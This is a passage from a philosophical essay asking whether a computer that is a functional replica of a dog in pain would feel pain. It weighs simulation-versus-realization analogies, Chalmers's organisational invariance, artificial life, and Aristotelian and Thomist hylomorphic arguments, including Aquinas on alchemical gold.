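The American philosopher Daniel Dennett discussed a simulated hurricane in *Why You Can't Make a Computer That Feels Pain* (1978). A program that simulates a hurricane produces descriptions of one, and nobody thinks it has failed because no wind blows. A program that simulated pain this way would produce descriptions of pain, so the absence of pain would not be evidence of anything special about pain or computers. Dennett therefore considered a robot that would have states like pain instead of describing them. He concluded that no robot could satisfy everything people ordinarily believe about pain, because some of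 those beliefs conflict, but that if scientists developed a good physiological theory of pain, engineers could in principle build a robot to fit it. The computer in the example, which withdraws a limb from damage, is more like Dennett's robot than his hurricane program.

### Calculators, chess games and letters

Reichert credits his main counterexample to his colleague Shamil Chandaria. In it, a program simulates the hardware of a pocket calculator. The simulated calculator has no plastic case or wires, but when a user enters 7 + 5, it displays 12. A shopkeeper could use either calculator to add up a bill. So a simulation of a thing can be a thing of that kind.

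A game of chess on a screen is also a real game. In *Artificial Intelligence: The Very Idea* (1985), the philosopher John Haugeland explained that the material makes no difference because chess depends only on which squares the pieces occupy and which moves the rules allow. People could play it with helicopters on rooftops. A billiards program is not billiards, because billiards depends on how solid balls roll and collide.

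According to the philosophy blog Conscious Entities, a letter written on a computer and sent as an email attachment is not a simulated letter, even though it never existed on paper, because the information matters more to a letter than its physical form does. The blog says this is plausibly even more true of consciousness. Rain, by contrast, must consist of water, so a critic who compares consciousness to rain already assumes that consciousness depends on its material. This criticism is fair, but it also applies to the comparison with a letter, which assumes that the material does not matter.

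These examples are also weak models for pain, because a dog's pain does not need anyone to interpret it. A letter is a letter because one person writes it for another to read, and a chess move counts as a move because the players accept the rules. Searle and Lerchner would say that even a pocket calculator adds only because people read its display as numbers. A functionalist might answer that the calculator's internal transitions do not need an interpreter, but that answer relies on the account of realization, and the calculator example is no evidence for that account.

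In *How Would You Know if You Synthesized a Thinking Thing?*, Kary and Mahner (2002) discuss an exchange between Fred Dretske and William Rapaport. Dretske argued in 1985 that simulated hurricanes do not blow down trees, so computers that simulate problem-solving do not solve problems. Rapaport replied in 1988 that they do, because a simulated solution to a problem really solves it. Kary and Mahner think neither argument bears on whether a computer can think. Problems and solutions are abstract, and people can represent them with any symbols they like. In their view, thinking beings are concrete things with physical properties, as hurricanes and trees are.

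To explain the difference, Kary and Mahner distinguish a thing's activities from its roles. A heart's activity is rhythmic contraction, and one of its roles is to pump blood around the body. Very different things can play the same role, but only something that undergoes the same changes can have the same activity. Kary and Mahner hold that thinking is an activity of brains, so a machine could at most take over some of the roles that thinking plays in human life, as an abacus does. A functionalist will reply that pain is a role. The distinction is useful, but we can't use it to draw a conclusion about the computer unless we already know whether pain is an activity or a role.

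### Diamonds, hearts and aircraft

Haugeland also distinguished imitation diamonds from synthetic ones. An imitation diamond is glass or some other material that looks like diamond, while a synthetic diamond is real diamond, carbon with the right crystal structure, made in a factory. He suggested that "synthetic intelligence" would be a better name for what researchers in artificial intelligence hope to make.

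The comparison with diamonds is a good answer to anyone who thinks a manufactured thing must be a fake, but Searle does not think this, since he allowed that a machine with the right causal powers could have a mind. (Whether being manufactured can matter in itself is a separate question, which philosophers have raised in discussions of alchemical gold and laboratory-made organisms.) A synthetic diamond has both the structure and the material of a natural one, which makes it a duplicate in Kanai and Ma's sense, whereas the computer has only the dog's organisation. If pain depends on its material, as diamond does, the computer's process is like the glass, and if pain does not, the comparison with diamonds is misleading.

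An artificial heart is made of different material from a natural one, but it pumps real blood. Harnad contrasts it with a computational heart, a computer that runs a perfect model of a heart and pumps nothing. Kary and Mahner make a similar contrast for digestion, which they provisionally define as breaking something down chemically and storing the released energy in molecules of another type. By this definition, many chemical factories digest, although they are not stomachs. A computer that runs a model of digestion does not digest, even if it shows realistic animations, because the required reactions do not take place in it.

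People often cite aircraft to show that a machine can do what an animal does without imitating it closely. An aeroplane flies without feathers or flapping wings. It flies because moving air holds it up, not because it shares a bird's internal organisation. A flight simulator might reproduce the organisation of an aeroplane's controls in great detail without flying. The comparison therefore supports the view that quite different mechanisms can produce pain, but not the claim that copying a dog's organisation is enough to produce it.

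### Chalmers's test

In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, written in 1993 and published in 2012, David Chalmers offers a test that sorts these cases. He calls the pattern of interaction among a system's parts its "causal topology", regardless of what the parts are made of or how they are physically connected. A property is an **organisational invariant** if every change that preserves this pattern also preserves the property. Such changes include moving or stretching the system, replacing a small part with another that does the same job, and replacing a mechanical link with an electrical one.

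Most properties are not organisational invariants, so they can change even when a system's causal topology does not. An engineer can land an aeroplane without changing its causal topology, but it will no longer be flying. If she gradually replaced the parts of a digestive system with metal, keeping the pattern of interactions, the system would eventually stop breaking down food. If someone replaces the toothpaste in a tube with peanut butter, it is no longer a tube of toothpaste.

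If being an X is an organisational invariant, then anything with the causal organisation of an X is itself an X, including a computer simulation if it has that organisation. Otherwise, a replica must also have whatever else an X requires, such as moving air for a hurricane. The table applies this to the examples.

| Thing | What makes it that thing | Does the replica qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Rainstorm | Falling water | A weather model does not |
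| Furnace | Giving off heat | A computer model does not heat a room |
| Stomach | Chemical breakdown of food in an animal's body | A computer model does not |
| Calculator | Transitions that lead from each sum to its answer | A simulated calculator does |
| Chess game | Positions and permitted moves | A game on a screen does |
| Letter | A written message from one person to another | A letter sent by email does |
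| Diamond | Carbon with a certain crystal structure | A synthetic diamond does; an imitation does not |
| Heart | Pumping blood, if hearts are a functional kind | An artificial heart does; a computer model does not |
| Flying thing | Moving through the air with the air's support | An aircraft does; a flight simulator does not |
| Pain | Disputed | A functional replica does, if causal organisation is enough |

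A replica is the same kind of thing as its original if it has whatever defines that kind. People know what defines rain and chess, so they can judge replicas of them without much difficulty. They disagree about what defines pain, and examples of other things cannot settle the disagreement. A critic who compares pain to rain assumes that pain depends on something besides organisation, while a functionalist who compares it to a calculation assumes that it does not. Each needs an account of experience to justify the comparison.

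Chalmers divides mental properties into psychological ones, such as learning and memory, which he defines by their causal role, and phenomenal ones, which consist in how something feels. Any system with the right causal organisation has the psychological properties more or less by definition, except where they also depend on the surroundings, as knowing that it is raining depends on the weather. The computer therefore really learns to avoid damage, just as the dog does. To show that experience is also an organisational invariant, Chalmers needs a separate argument, and he uses the thought experiments about replacing neurons with chips rather than the analogy with calculators.

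Harnad rejects that argument. The man with the switch in his head cannot report a change in his experience, but only because Chalmers has stipulated that his behaviour stays the same. Harnad concludes that the man's silence is no evidence that his experience is unchanged. He allows that experience might require only a particular physical process, as heating does, and that materials other than neurons might supply it. Chalmers replied that Harnad includes a thing's specific physical nature in its causal structure, whereas he means only the pattern. They agree that the pattern is not enough for digestion but disagree about whether it is enough for experience.

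### Water in a simulated world

Some functionalists reply that a simulated storm does make things wet, but only simulated things. In a 1981 dialogue about the Turing test by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, one character objects that a simulated hurricane is not a real one. Another answers that the simulation's wind and rain exist at a higher level of description than the changing numbers in the computer's memory, so an observer needs "computational glasses" to see them.

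In a more careful analysis of the water case, Kanai and Ma argue that whether a simulated lake is wet depends on which causal relations someone is asking about, and at what level. The lake does not wet the computer or the room, but inside the simulated world it may make a virtual body float, dissolve virtual salt or cause a virtual swimmer to register the cold. On their view, a critic who points to the dry room is looking for wetness in the wrong relations. They give the same answer to the objection that a simulated brain is not living tissue.

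Kary and Mahner had already objected to this kind of reply in 2002. Some of their opponents admitted that a computer model of a fire is not hot, but added that it should contain a model of heat. Kary and Mahner answered that a model of heat is not heat either. If it were, they argued, people could live on computer models of food cooked over computer models of fire.

The joke does not quite work against Kanai and Ma, because they do not claim that simulated water could quench anyone's thirst outside the computer. But the objection behind it is serious. When a virtual boat floats, some states of the machine change in a way that depends on other states. These changes may have the same pattern as floating, but no liquid holds anything up. Calling this floating in the ordinary sense assumes that the pattern is enough. Similarly, a virtual swimmer who registers the cold also feels it only if a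 simulated creature can feel, which is the point in dispute. Reichert makes a similar remark in a footnote, where he says that whether a simulated agent could rightly say that simulated rain makes things wet presumably depends on whether computational functionalism is true.

Kanai and Ma's diagnosis is therefore a good answer to anyone who thinks a simulated brain can't be conscious because a simulated storm leaves the room dry, but it gives no independent reason to think a simulated brain is conscious. The computer in the example has a real limb, so it does not need a virtual world. Harnad accepts that a robot needs real sensors and moving parts, but he doubts that engineers could confine everything else to a computing core, because he thinks sensing and moving make up most of what the whole brain does. He regards this as an empirical question, and adds that even a robot that could do everything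 a person can do for a lifetime might not feel anything.

Chalmers has also asked when a virtual X is a real X. In *The Virtual as the Digital*, he defends the view that virtual objects are digital objects, roughly data structures in a computer. On this view, a virtual cat exists and has effects, for example on what a player sees, but it does not follow that it is a cat. Chalmers holds that a virtual calculator is a calculator, because being a calculator is an organisational invariant, but that a virtual car is not a car in the ordinary sense.

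Beisbart (2019), in *Virtual Realism*, argues that if Chalmers is right that virtual objects are real digital objects, the same should be true of the objects in scientific simulations, such as the storm in a weather model. Chalmers can accept this without implying that the simulated storm makes anything wet, because the digital object is not a storm. Champagne (2024), in *The Virtual isn't Real*, rejects this view altogether and objects that Chalmers argues from an idealised simulation that is perfect and permanent.

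Even the calculator analogy is open to dispute. Juul, in *Virtual Reality*, agrees that a virtual calculator can do the same calculations as a desktop one, but suggests that Chalmers takes too narrow a view of desktop calculators. A desktop calculator can also hold down a pile of papers or break when someone drops it. Most people would say that these features do not matter to its being a calculator, because they know what calculators are for. Setting aside the features of nerve tissue in the same way would require first knowing what pain is.

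### Artificial life

Biologists and computer scientists have had a similar dispute about life. In the late 1980s the American computer scientist Christopher Langton helped found artificial life, a field whose researchers try to produce lifelike behaviour in computers and other artificial media. Banham's *Transcendental Philosophy and Artificial Life* quotes Langton describing life as "a property of the organization of matter", not of the matter itself. In Chalmers's terms, he holds that life is an organisational invariant.

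Langton treated an organism as a large population of simple machines. Each machine follows rules about its immediate neighbours. No rule governs the whole population, and its complex behaviour emerges from these local interactions. He also equated a machine with an algorithm, a set of rules that stays the same whatever the machine is made of. If an organism is a population of such machines, an organism could exist in a computer.

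In Thomas Ray's program Tierra, a well-known example, short programs copy themselves in a computer's memory and compete for space and processing time. Copying errors produce new varieties, including parasites that use other programs' instructions to copy themselves. Researchers who agree with Langton can describe this as evolution among living things, while their critics can describe it as a model of evolution.

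The American theoretical biologist Howard Pattee objected in 1989 that Langton and his colleagues had not distinguished a simulation of life from a realization of it. By "realization" he meant an actual living system, not what Kanai and Ma mean by the term. A simulation represents life in symbols, and Pattee held that making it more accurate does not turn it into a realization. In *The Physics of Symbols*, he describes the work of Langton, Ray and others as modelling life while disregarding elementary physical laws altogether. For instance, a program in Tierra never has to find the materials for the memory it occupies. Bedau cites Pattee among those who ridicule the idea that a computer simulation could literally be alive. But Pattee's distinction allows for artificial organisms, since someone might build a realization by other means.

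Pattee's objection resembles Searle's storm analogy, and Langton can answer it as functionalists answer Searle. If life is only organisation, a computer with the right organisation is alive, even if we call it a simulation. The dispute again depends on what life is. Kary and Mahner report that the philosopher Margaret Boden thinks growth and reproduction can arguably be defined functionally, but metabolism cannot. They deny that even growth can be defined this way, since they define it as an increase in mass, which a program does not undergo when it takes up more memory.

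Artificial life researchers have not settled the question by building systems. Rennard (2004), in *Perspectives for Strong Artificial Life*, argues that the computational view of life "remains a matter of faith", and adds that life is hard to define because we know only one instance of it. Chu and Ho (2007), in *Computational Realizations of Living Systems*, found neither a convincing example of a living system in a computer nor a firm argument that one is impossible.

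Anyone can inspect everything that a program in Tierra does. If two biologists agreed about all of it and still disagreed about whether the program was alive, they might differ only over how to use the word "alive". By contrast, people who agreed about everything the damaged computer does could still have a disagreement about whether it feels anything that is not just about a word. But if Seth is right that only living things are conscious, Langton's question has to be answered first, because a computer that is not alive could not be in pain.

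## How hylomorphism grounds kinds in natural faculties

Hylomorphists agree with Seth that only living things feel pain, but for a different reason. They think that feeling is the exercise of a faculty, and that an animal has its faculties because of the form that makes it an animal. If a thing lacks the faculty, nothing that happens in it can be pain, however closely it resembles what happens in an animal in pain.

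### The soul as a form

In *On the Soul*, Aristotle distinguishes matter, form and the compound of the two. Matter is potentially a thing of some kind, and form makes it actually one. The soul is the form of a living body, not a second body inside it. Aristotle thought it pointless to ask whether soul and body are one, just as it is pointless to ask whether a piece of wax and the shape a seal has pressed into it are one.

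Aristotle calls the soul the first actuality of a natural body that potentially has life. By "first" he means having an ability, as opposed to using it. A geometer has her knowledge even while she sleeps, and she uses it when she works through a proof. The soul is like the knowledge she has while asleep, because a sleeping dog is just as alive as a waking one. A body "potentially has life" if it is able to carry on the activities of living. Only a body that still has its soul can do this, so a corpse does not potentially have life. The body must also have organs, though these can be as simple as a plant's roots, which Aristotle compares to a mouth because both take in food.

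Aristotle criticised earlier thinkers for putting a soul into a body without specifying what sort of body it had to be. He held that a form comes about only in matter that suits it, so not just anything could have a soul. But his general definition of the soul leaves open how much the suitable materials might vary.

### Powers, activities and objects

Plants can feed themselves, grow and reproduce. Animals can also perceive, and human beings can also reason. (Aristotle lists desire and movement from place to place as well.) These powers form a series in which each of the main ones presupposes those before it. Aristotle compares this to the way a square potentially contains a triangle. Plants feed without perceiving, but no mortal being perceives without being able to feed itself. Every animal has touch, the most basic sense, because animals use it to detect whether food is dry or moist, hot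 or cold.

Pain comes into the series with perception. Aristotle holds that anything that perceives can also feel pleasure and pain, and that anything that feels these has desires. He applies this to insects cut in two. Each half keeps moving and perceiving for a time, so he concludes that it must also feel pleasure and pain and have desires. The dog's pain therefore belongs to its sensitive power, and the dog can feel it without being able to reason.

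Aristotle defines each of these powers by its activity, and each activity by what it is directed at. The power of nutrition is the power to feed, and feeding is directed at food. Sight is the power to see, and seeing is directed at colours and other visible things. This definition of sight does not depend on the structure of the eye, so a dog and a bee can both have sight although their eyes are built differently.

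The rule does not settle whether a camera connected to a computer has sight. It implies that two things have the same power if they perform the same activity on the same objects. The camera and computer also respond to colours, but the dispute is about whether they perform the same activity as a dog that sees. Hylomorphists answer by asking what sort of thing performs the activity.

### Vines and hammocks

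In his *Physics*, Aristotle separated natural things from artefacts. The American philosopher Edward Feser illustrates the distinction with a liana vine in *Substance, teleology, and intentionality* (2023). He says the vine is a natural thing because its characteristic changes, such as sinking roots, drawing up water and climbing towards the light, come from within it. If Tarzan ties several living vines together to make a hammock, the hammock is an artefact because nothing in the vines makes them keep that shape, so Tarzan has to prune them and retie the knots.

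Feser distinguishes the vine from the hammock in two further ways. The vine has powers that are more than the sum of the powers of its cells and molecules, whereas the hammock's power to hold a sleeping man comes entirely from the vines and from Tarzan's intention to use them that way. The vine also has ends of its own, such as reaching the light, whereas holding a sleeper is only Tarzan's end. Traditionally, the vine is said to have a **substantial form**, which makes it a single thing of its kind with the powers of that kind. The hammock has only an **accidental form**, an arrangement of things that already exist and keep their own natures, and it is not a living thing even though the vines are alive.

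The same distinction applies to change. In *Hylomorphism* (2023), Simpson contrasts a scholar who learns something with a warrior who dies. The scholar gains an accidental form and remains the same person, but the warrior ceases to exist. When an animal eats a plant, the plant also ceases to exist, and its matter takes on the form of the animal. Tying vines into a hammock is like the scholar's change, because the vines are still vines afterwards.

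Hylomorphists use substantial forms to explain why things belong to kinds. David Oderberg asks what holds an animal's defining properties together. The sugar glider has both a gliding membrane and a pouch, while the flying squirrel has only the membrane and the kangaroo has only the pouch. Since these properties can occur separately, something must explain why the sugar glider has both. Boyd would look for a mechanism that keeps the properties together. Oderberg (2018), in *The great unifier*, argues that the explanation is the animal's substantial form. He also holds that each substance has only one such form, so a grey kangaroo is a kangaroo, a marsupial and a mammal because of the same form.

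On this account, members of a kind resemble one another because they have the same sort of form, and the resemblance is not what makes them members. A functional replica could therefore resemble the dog in every respect an engineer can copy and still belong to a different kind.

Feser counts computers as artefacts. If he is right, the silicon and copper in a computer keep their own natures, like the vines in the hammock, and engineers have arranged them for purposes that are not the computer's own. Some philosophers deny that all manufactured things must be like this, but the argument against the replica depends on the assumption that computers are.

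### Acting for its own sake

Oderberg uses the term **immanent causation** for the way a living thing changes from within. The process begins and ends in the same agent, for the sake of what he calls its self-perfection. When a dog digests a meal or its cut paw heals, the dog is both the source of the process and the thing that benefits. By "self-perfection" Oderberg means that an organism tends towards the best condition it can reach, given its kind and surroundings, not that it strives towards some ideal. This tendency doesn't require thought, so even a tree has it.

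When the dog pulls its paw away from the glass, it seems to act for its own sake in this way. But the computer also withdraws its limb, which protects the computer. Feser would presumably say that protecting the limb is the engineers' goal rather than the computer's. To defend this reply, he needs a way to tell whose goal it is.

The philosopher Matthew Tugby argues in *Organic Powers* (2020) that this is difficult, because many causal processes begin and end in the same thing. A spaceship coasting through empty space keeps moving because of its own inertia, but nobody thinks it is alive. So the phrase "for the sake of the agent" has to distinguish living things from nonliving things.

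Tugby tests this phrase on the water cycle, an example he takes from Oderberg's earlier work. Water evaporates, condenses and falls as rain, and each stage helps keep the cycle going. Oderberg accepts that the stages have functions. After a drought the cycle returns to its usual rhythm, which looks like repair. Oderberg replies that the water cycle, unlike an organism, does not flourish, because nothing is good for evaporation. Tugby objects that if we must already know what an organism is to understand flourishing, it is circular to define organisms as things that act for their own flourishing. But if we can understand flourishing independently, he finds it hard to see why a water cycle in good working order is not flourishing.

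One way to draw a sharp line between organisms and other things, which Tugby explores, is to accept as a basic fact that staying alive has value for an organism and that this value gives people moral obligations. Most people would feel some obligation not to stop a horse from eating grass, but nobody feels this about a rock. The proposal works only for someone willing to believe in a kind of value that biologists cannot detect. Tugby also considers that there may be no sharp line, and that the water cycle may maintain itself in a simpler and less varied way than an organism does. He thinks the concept of an organism would still be sound even then. He adds that if organisms differ from other things in their powers, it should not matter whether those powers evolved or someone designed them, so philosophers should not be too quick to rule out living artificial agents.

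Oderberg concedes that not everything with immanent causation is an organism. An organ takes in nutrients and repairs itself, and an ant colony works for its own good. On his account, an organ is tightly unified but serves the organism it belongs to, while a colony serves nothing larger in this way but is only loosely unified. Only an organism is both tightly unified and independent, and Oderberg thinks that only a substantial form can explain this. His concession means that observing that a thing looks after itself is not enough to tell whether it has its own substantial form.

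Given Tugby's dilemma, a critic who denies that the computer "really" protects itself for its own sake needs an independent account of flourishing. Without one, the critic is only repeating the claim that the computer is not an organism.

### Eyes in name only

Aristotle argues that if an eye were an animal, sight would be its soul, because sight is what makes an eye an eye. An eye that has lost its sight is therefore an eye in name only, like the eye of a statue. In another translation of this passage, from *De Anima* II.1, it is an eye only "homonymously". Two things are homonymous if they share a name but not a definition, like the bank of a river and a bank that lends money. Aristotle extends the point to whole bodies, so a dead dog is a dog in name only. A sleeping dog's closed eyes are still real eyes because they have the power of sight.

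Aristotle's rule is stricter than Millikan's account of function. A deformed heart that cannot pump is still a heart on Millikan's account, but on Aristotle's rule it would be a heart only in name.

Hylomorphists often compare artificial minds to painted eyes, which are eyes in name only, or homonymously, because they cannot see. But homonymy shows only that a function is necessary for belonging to a kind, which is less than the comparison suggests. Nothing is an eye unless it can see, but it doesn't follow that anything that can see is an eye, or that anything that does the outward work of an eye can see. So homonymy doesn't support functionalists, who need the function to be sufficient.

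But the rule by itself does not support the hylomorphist either. A painted eye is not a real eye because it does nothing that eyes do, whereas a functional replica of an eye would distinguish colours, track moving objects and guide a limb. To show that the replica is an eye in name only, the hylomorphist must show that it lacks the power of sight even though it does these things, and the example of the painted eye does not help to show that. Similarly, a drawing of a yelping dog is obviously not in pain, but the computer differs from the drawing in just the respects that functionalists think are important.

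Aristotle gives a further reason why function is not sufficient, using the chapter's other example, an axe. If an axe were a natural body, being an axe would be its soul, and if it lost this it would be an axe only in name. But he says an axe has no soul, despite having a function, because a soul belongs only to a natural body that has a source of motion and rest in itself. Scholars disagree about how close this chapter comes to functionalism, but it clearly requires more than the ability to perform a function.

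### The argument against the replica

With these ideas in place, the hylomorphic argument against the computer's pain runs as follows:

1. To feel pain is to exercise a sensitive faculty.
2. Only a living substance has a sensitive faculty, and it has the faculty because of its substantial form.
3. A computer has only an accidental form, so it is not a living substance.
4. The computer therefore has no sensitive faculty.
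5. Nothing that happens in the computer is pain, even if its causal organisation matches the dog's exactly.

The conclusion follows from the premises. Kanai and Ma ask critics to name something that experience requires and the replica lacks. The storm analogy doesn't do this, but a hylomorphist can answer that the replica lacks a faculty. The remaining questions are whether the premises are true and what sort of evidence could bear on them.

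A functionalist could accept the first premise if "faculty" just means an ability, since anything that feels pain is able to feel pain. The premise is controversial only if a faculty is more than a causal organisation, which the second premise adds.

The second premise is largely metaphysical. Oderberg says that no biologist could discover substantial forms, because they are not the sort of thing that scientists detect. Philosophers infer them because, in his view, nothing else explains the unity of an organism. An opponent would have to offer a better explanation of that unity or deny that it needs a special one.

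Aristotle also supports the premise by observing that nothing mortal perceives without being able to feed itself. This could turn out to be false, but it is hard to test because every creature we know to perceive is alive.

Arguing that a computer feels nothing because it is not alive also risks circularity. Aristotle says that we call a thing alive if it has even one of several powers, including perception, thought, movement and nutrition. By this standard, a computer that felt pain would be alive for that reason alone. A critic who says the computer is not alive has therefore already assumed that it feels nothing, and needs a test of life that does not mention feeling. The best candidate in Aristotle is nutrition, which he describes as the power that preserves a living thing as the sort of thing it is. Engineers could check whether a machine uses what it takes in to rebuild its own parts,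 which a computer that only draws current from a wall socket does not do.

The third premise seems easier to test, at least if Feser's marks are reliable. An engineer can work out what a chip will do from its transistors and their connections, which suggests that the chip has no powers beyond those of its arranged parts. But a physiologist might one day do the same for a dog, and the test would then count against the dog's substantial form as well as the computer's. Simpson accepts that this matters, arguing that organisms need substantial forms to have irreducible powers that affect how nature unfolds.

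If he is right that they make such a difference, the argument is hard to apply to a perfect replica. Suppose the dog's sensitive faculty affects what its body does in ways that its parts and their arrangement would not produce on their own. Then a computer without the faculty should fail to match the dog somewhere, and scientists could look for the failure. Such a failure would be evidence for hylomorphism, but it would also mean that the computer in the example could not exist. If instead the faculty makes no difference to the pattern of causes and effects, the computer can match the dog, but no experiment could reveal what the computer lacks.

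A hylomorphist can respond that different powers may have the same effects. Michael Augros, a philosopher at Thomas Aquinas College, makes a similar point about understanding in the National Catholic Register interview *No, AI Doesn’t Have a Soul*. He holds that AI systems produce speech and music, which in human beings would be effects of understanding, by mechanical calculation and without any act of understanding. He compares them to a thesaurus, which contains more words than its owner knows but does not know any of them. But a thesaurus shares almost none of a person's causal organisation, and the hylomorphist's response is harder to defend for a replica that matches its original in every internal step as well as in its output.

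### Sense and intellect

Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian who developed Aristotle's philosophy, distinguished sharply between sensing and understanding. He held that sensation, imagination, memory and emotion are powers an animal exercises through its bodily organs. A dog's soul has no activity apart from the dog's body and does not survive the dog's death. He held that understanding is not the activity of any organ, and concluded that the human intellect is immaterial. Aristotle had been more cautious, writing that there was no evidence yet about the mind, but that it seemed to be a different kind of soul, and the only kind that could exist apart from the others.

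Aquinas's followers can therefore argue against artificial minds with an argument about intellect or one about sense. The argument about intellect is that understanding is immaterial, so no purely material thing can understand. Oderberg, in *Hylemorphic Dualism* (2005), calls reasoning an essentially immaterial operation and infers that the human soul is immaterial and can exist without a body.

Feser argues that thought is immaterial. He starts from an example by the philosopher W. V. Quine, in which someone says "gavagai" when a rabbit runs past. The physical facts are consistent with the word meaning either "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part". Quine and Dennett conclude that there is no fact about which it means, and that the same is true of thoughts. Feser agrees that physical facts leave meaning open, but he thinks it is incoherent to deny that thoughts have definite meanings, so he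 concludes that thought is not physical.

If this argument works, it rules out thinking computers without any premise about artefacts, but it also implies that a living brain could not think by itself. It doesn't apply to the dog's pain, because a dog can be in pain without having any thought with a definite meaning, and on Aquinas's view it feels pain with its body. So a follower of Aquinas cannot deny that the computer is in pain just because it is purely material. He needs the argument about sense, which depends on the computer's form.

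Oderberg rejects the argument that experience cannot be part of doing arithmetic because computers do arithmetic without it. He replies that its proponents assume that people and computers do the same thing when they add two and two, which is what they would have to prove. He thinks that there is something it is like for a person to calculate. This is a reason not to treat human arithmetic as an obvious case of an activity that a machine can share, though it does not refute Chandaria's calculator analogy, which compares a simulated calculator with a plastic one rather than with a person.

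Other arguments against machine understanding do not depend on hylomorphism. Menuge (2025), in *Powers of the Soul Beyond AI*, argues that a language model can find a valid rule of logic in its training data but has no insight into why the rule is valid. Retraining the model on enough bad arguments would make it stop applying the rule, whereas a student who had followed the proof would keep it. Menuge leans towards substance dualism, on which the soul is a thing in its own right and not the form of a body, but he says his arguments do not decide between dualism and hylomorphism.

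Menuge holds that every pain must belong to a single subject, and that a machine is only a shifting collection of separate parts. This resembles the hylomorphic claim that a computer is not one substance. But he says the same of any physical system, and a dog's brain also has separable parts. So his point distinguishes a computer from a dog only if the dog has some source of unity that the computer lacks, such as a substantial form or an immaterial soul.

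### Tabaczek and Augros on artificial systems

Mariusz Tabaczek relies mainly on the argument about intellect in *Virtuous AI?* (2024), where he asks whether an artificial system could have virtues such as prudence. He considers "strong AI", meaning a machine with all the mental powers of a human being, including consciousness. He thinks hylomorphists would most likely dismiss the idea, because they hold that the specifically human powers belong to an immaterial soul and cannot develop from a purely material base.

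This argument concerns powers that only human beings have. Dogs feel pain without those powers, so the argument does not apply to the computer in the example. Tabaczek remarks that emotions seem proper to humans and higher animals, but he does not argue that an artefact could not have a sensitive faculty.

Tabaczek does, however, defend a premise that such an argument would need. He describes AI systems as artefacts and aggregates, whose parts have only an accidental unity and whose goals come from their designers. He calls their behaviour "teleonomy", the biologist Colin Pittendrigh's word for behaviour that a program directs towards a goal. In a note he considers whether new dispositions that emerge in such a system might be a rudimentary form of the goal-directedness that Aristotle found in nature, and answers that they would still derive from goals that engineers had introduced. That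 seems true, but a puppy's dispositions also derive from something outside it, its parents. Tabaczek would have to explain why a puppy's inherited goals can be its own if a machine's engineered goals never can.

Tabaczek is willing to speak of "artificial" or "machine" prudence, for instance in a medical system that fits a treatment to a particular patient. He admits that some traditional philosophers will object that this blurs the line between people and machines. He uses the qualifier to keep the two distinct. Much as with Aristotle's homonyms, the machine's prudence shares a name with human prudence but needs its own definition.

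In *AI Has No Soul — and Never Will*, a newspaper commentary in the National Catholic Register, Augros uses both arguments but keeps them separate. His argument about intellect starts from the Catholic Catechism, which teaches that intellect and will are powers of a spiritual soul and that God creates every such soul directly. Augros infers that no engineer can make one. A reader who doesn't accept the Catechism would need a philosophical argument instead, such as Feser's.

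Augros admits that the doctrine is less explicit on sensation. His argument is close to the numbered one above. An animal's soul makes its body a single living thing that can feel. The form of an AI system is only a structure that someone has imposed on its components, like the shape of a bronze statue. The bronze was bronze before the sculptor cast it and still is afterwards. Likewise, a computer's design does not make its components what they are or turn them into one living being. Augros concludes that an AI system is not alive and feels nothing.

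Augros extends this to computers that engineers might build from living nerve cells. The cells would be alive, but the engineers' arrangement would neither give them life nor make them one animal. This case separates hylomorphism from the view that pain depends on nerve tissue. That view gives some reason to take a computer made of neurons seriously as a candidate for pain. For Augros, the computer is like Feser's hammock, which is not alive even though it is made of living vines.

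Augros says little in the commentary to show that a network of cultured neurons could never form one living thing. The cells in a dog are also alive, and they form a single animal. Biologists could test whether the network had begun to feed and repair itself as one body, as a dog's cells do. If it had, Augros could still object that engineers organised it, but he would then have to explain why an organism's origin should matter once it can maintain itself.

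## Whether a manufactured thing can have a natural form

Augros's verdict on computers made of nerve cells depends on the premise that a manufactured thing has only an accidental form. The premise can't be true of everything people make. If a chemist burns hydrogen in oxygen, she gets water that freezes, boils and dissolves salt like rainwater, and a hylomorphist has no reason to call it water in name only. According to *Conclusions*, the final chapter of a Cambridge University Press book on artefacts in Aristotle, his definition of an artefact excludes members of natural kinds that people have produced, such as the domestic olive. A farmer may breed and plant the tree, but it grows by a principle of its own. So someone who says that the computer feels nothing has to show that it lacks the right sort of form, not just that engineers built it.

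### Water, gold and vitriol

The traditional rule for such cases comes from Aquinas's *On Alchemy*, a short extract about which water is suitable for baptism. He says human art gives things only accidental forms unless it applies "the proper agent to the proper material", as when someone sets fire to something combustible and the flame does the burning. The chemist's water is real water by this rule, because the hydrogen and oxygen react by their own powers and she only brings them together. Aquinas thought people could even produce certain animals this way, from rotting matter. He was wrong about the biology, but he evidently saw no contradiction in a person causing a living, sensing thing to exist.

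Gold was a harder case, because medieval philosophers disagreed about whether alchemists could make it. Tarrant's *Between Aquinas and Eymerich* reports that Aquinas, in a commentary on Peter Lombard's *Sentences* finished in the early 1250s, denied that art could change a substantial form and concluded that alchemists produce only a material similar to gold. He was discussing the power of demons, who he thought could change things only by manipulating natural agents, as human craftsmen do. He took up the Persian philosopher Avicenna's maxim that alchemists should know that species cannot be transformed. Avicenna's reason was that human beings do not know the underlying differences that make each metal what it is, which leaves open whether better-informed alchemists could succeed.

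About twenty years later Aquinas was less strict. In the *Summa Theologiae* (translated on New Advent as *Question 77. Cheating, which is committed in buying and selling*), he considers a merchant who sells alchemical gold as real gold. If the metal lacks the true nature of gold, the sale is fraudulent, even if the metal makes good cups. But if alchemists were to produce real gold, the merchant could lawfully sell it as genuine, because nothing prevents art from using natural causes to produce "natural and true effects". Aquinas does not claim that anyone has done this. He says that real gold, unlike the alchemical kind, makes people joyful and helps against certain illnesses, and that it stays pure for longer. A modern chemist would use different tests, but would also infer the metal's nature from what it does.

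In *The Origin of Forms and Qualities* (1666), the chemist Robert Boyle used the manufacture of vitriol to argue against substantial forms altogether. Aristotelians regarded vitriol, a crystalline salt, as a natural body with a form of its own. Miners dug it from the ground, but a chemist could also make green vitriol by dissolving iron in acid and leaving the solution to crystallise. Boyle argued that the artificial crystals have the same qualities as the mined ones, although the chemist has only combined particles of metal with particles of acid. If the combination explains the qualities of the artificial vitriol, it presumably explains those of the mined vitriol too, and neither needs a substantial form.

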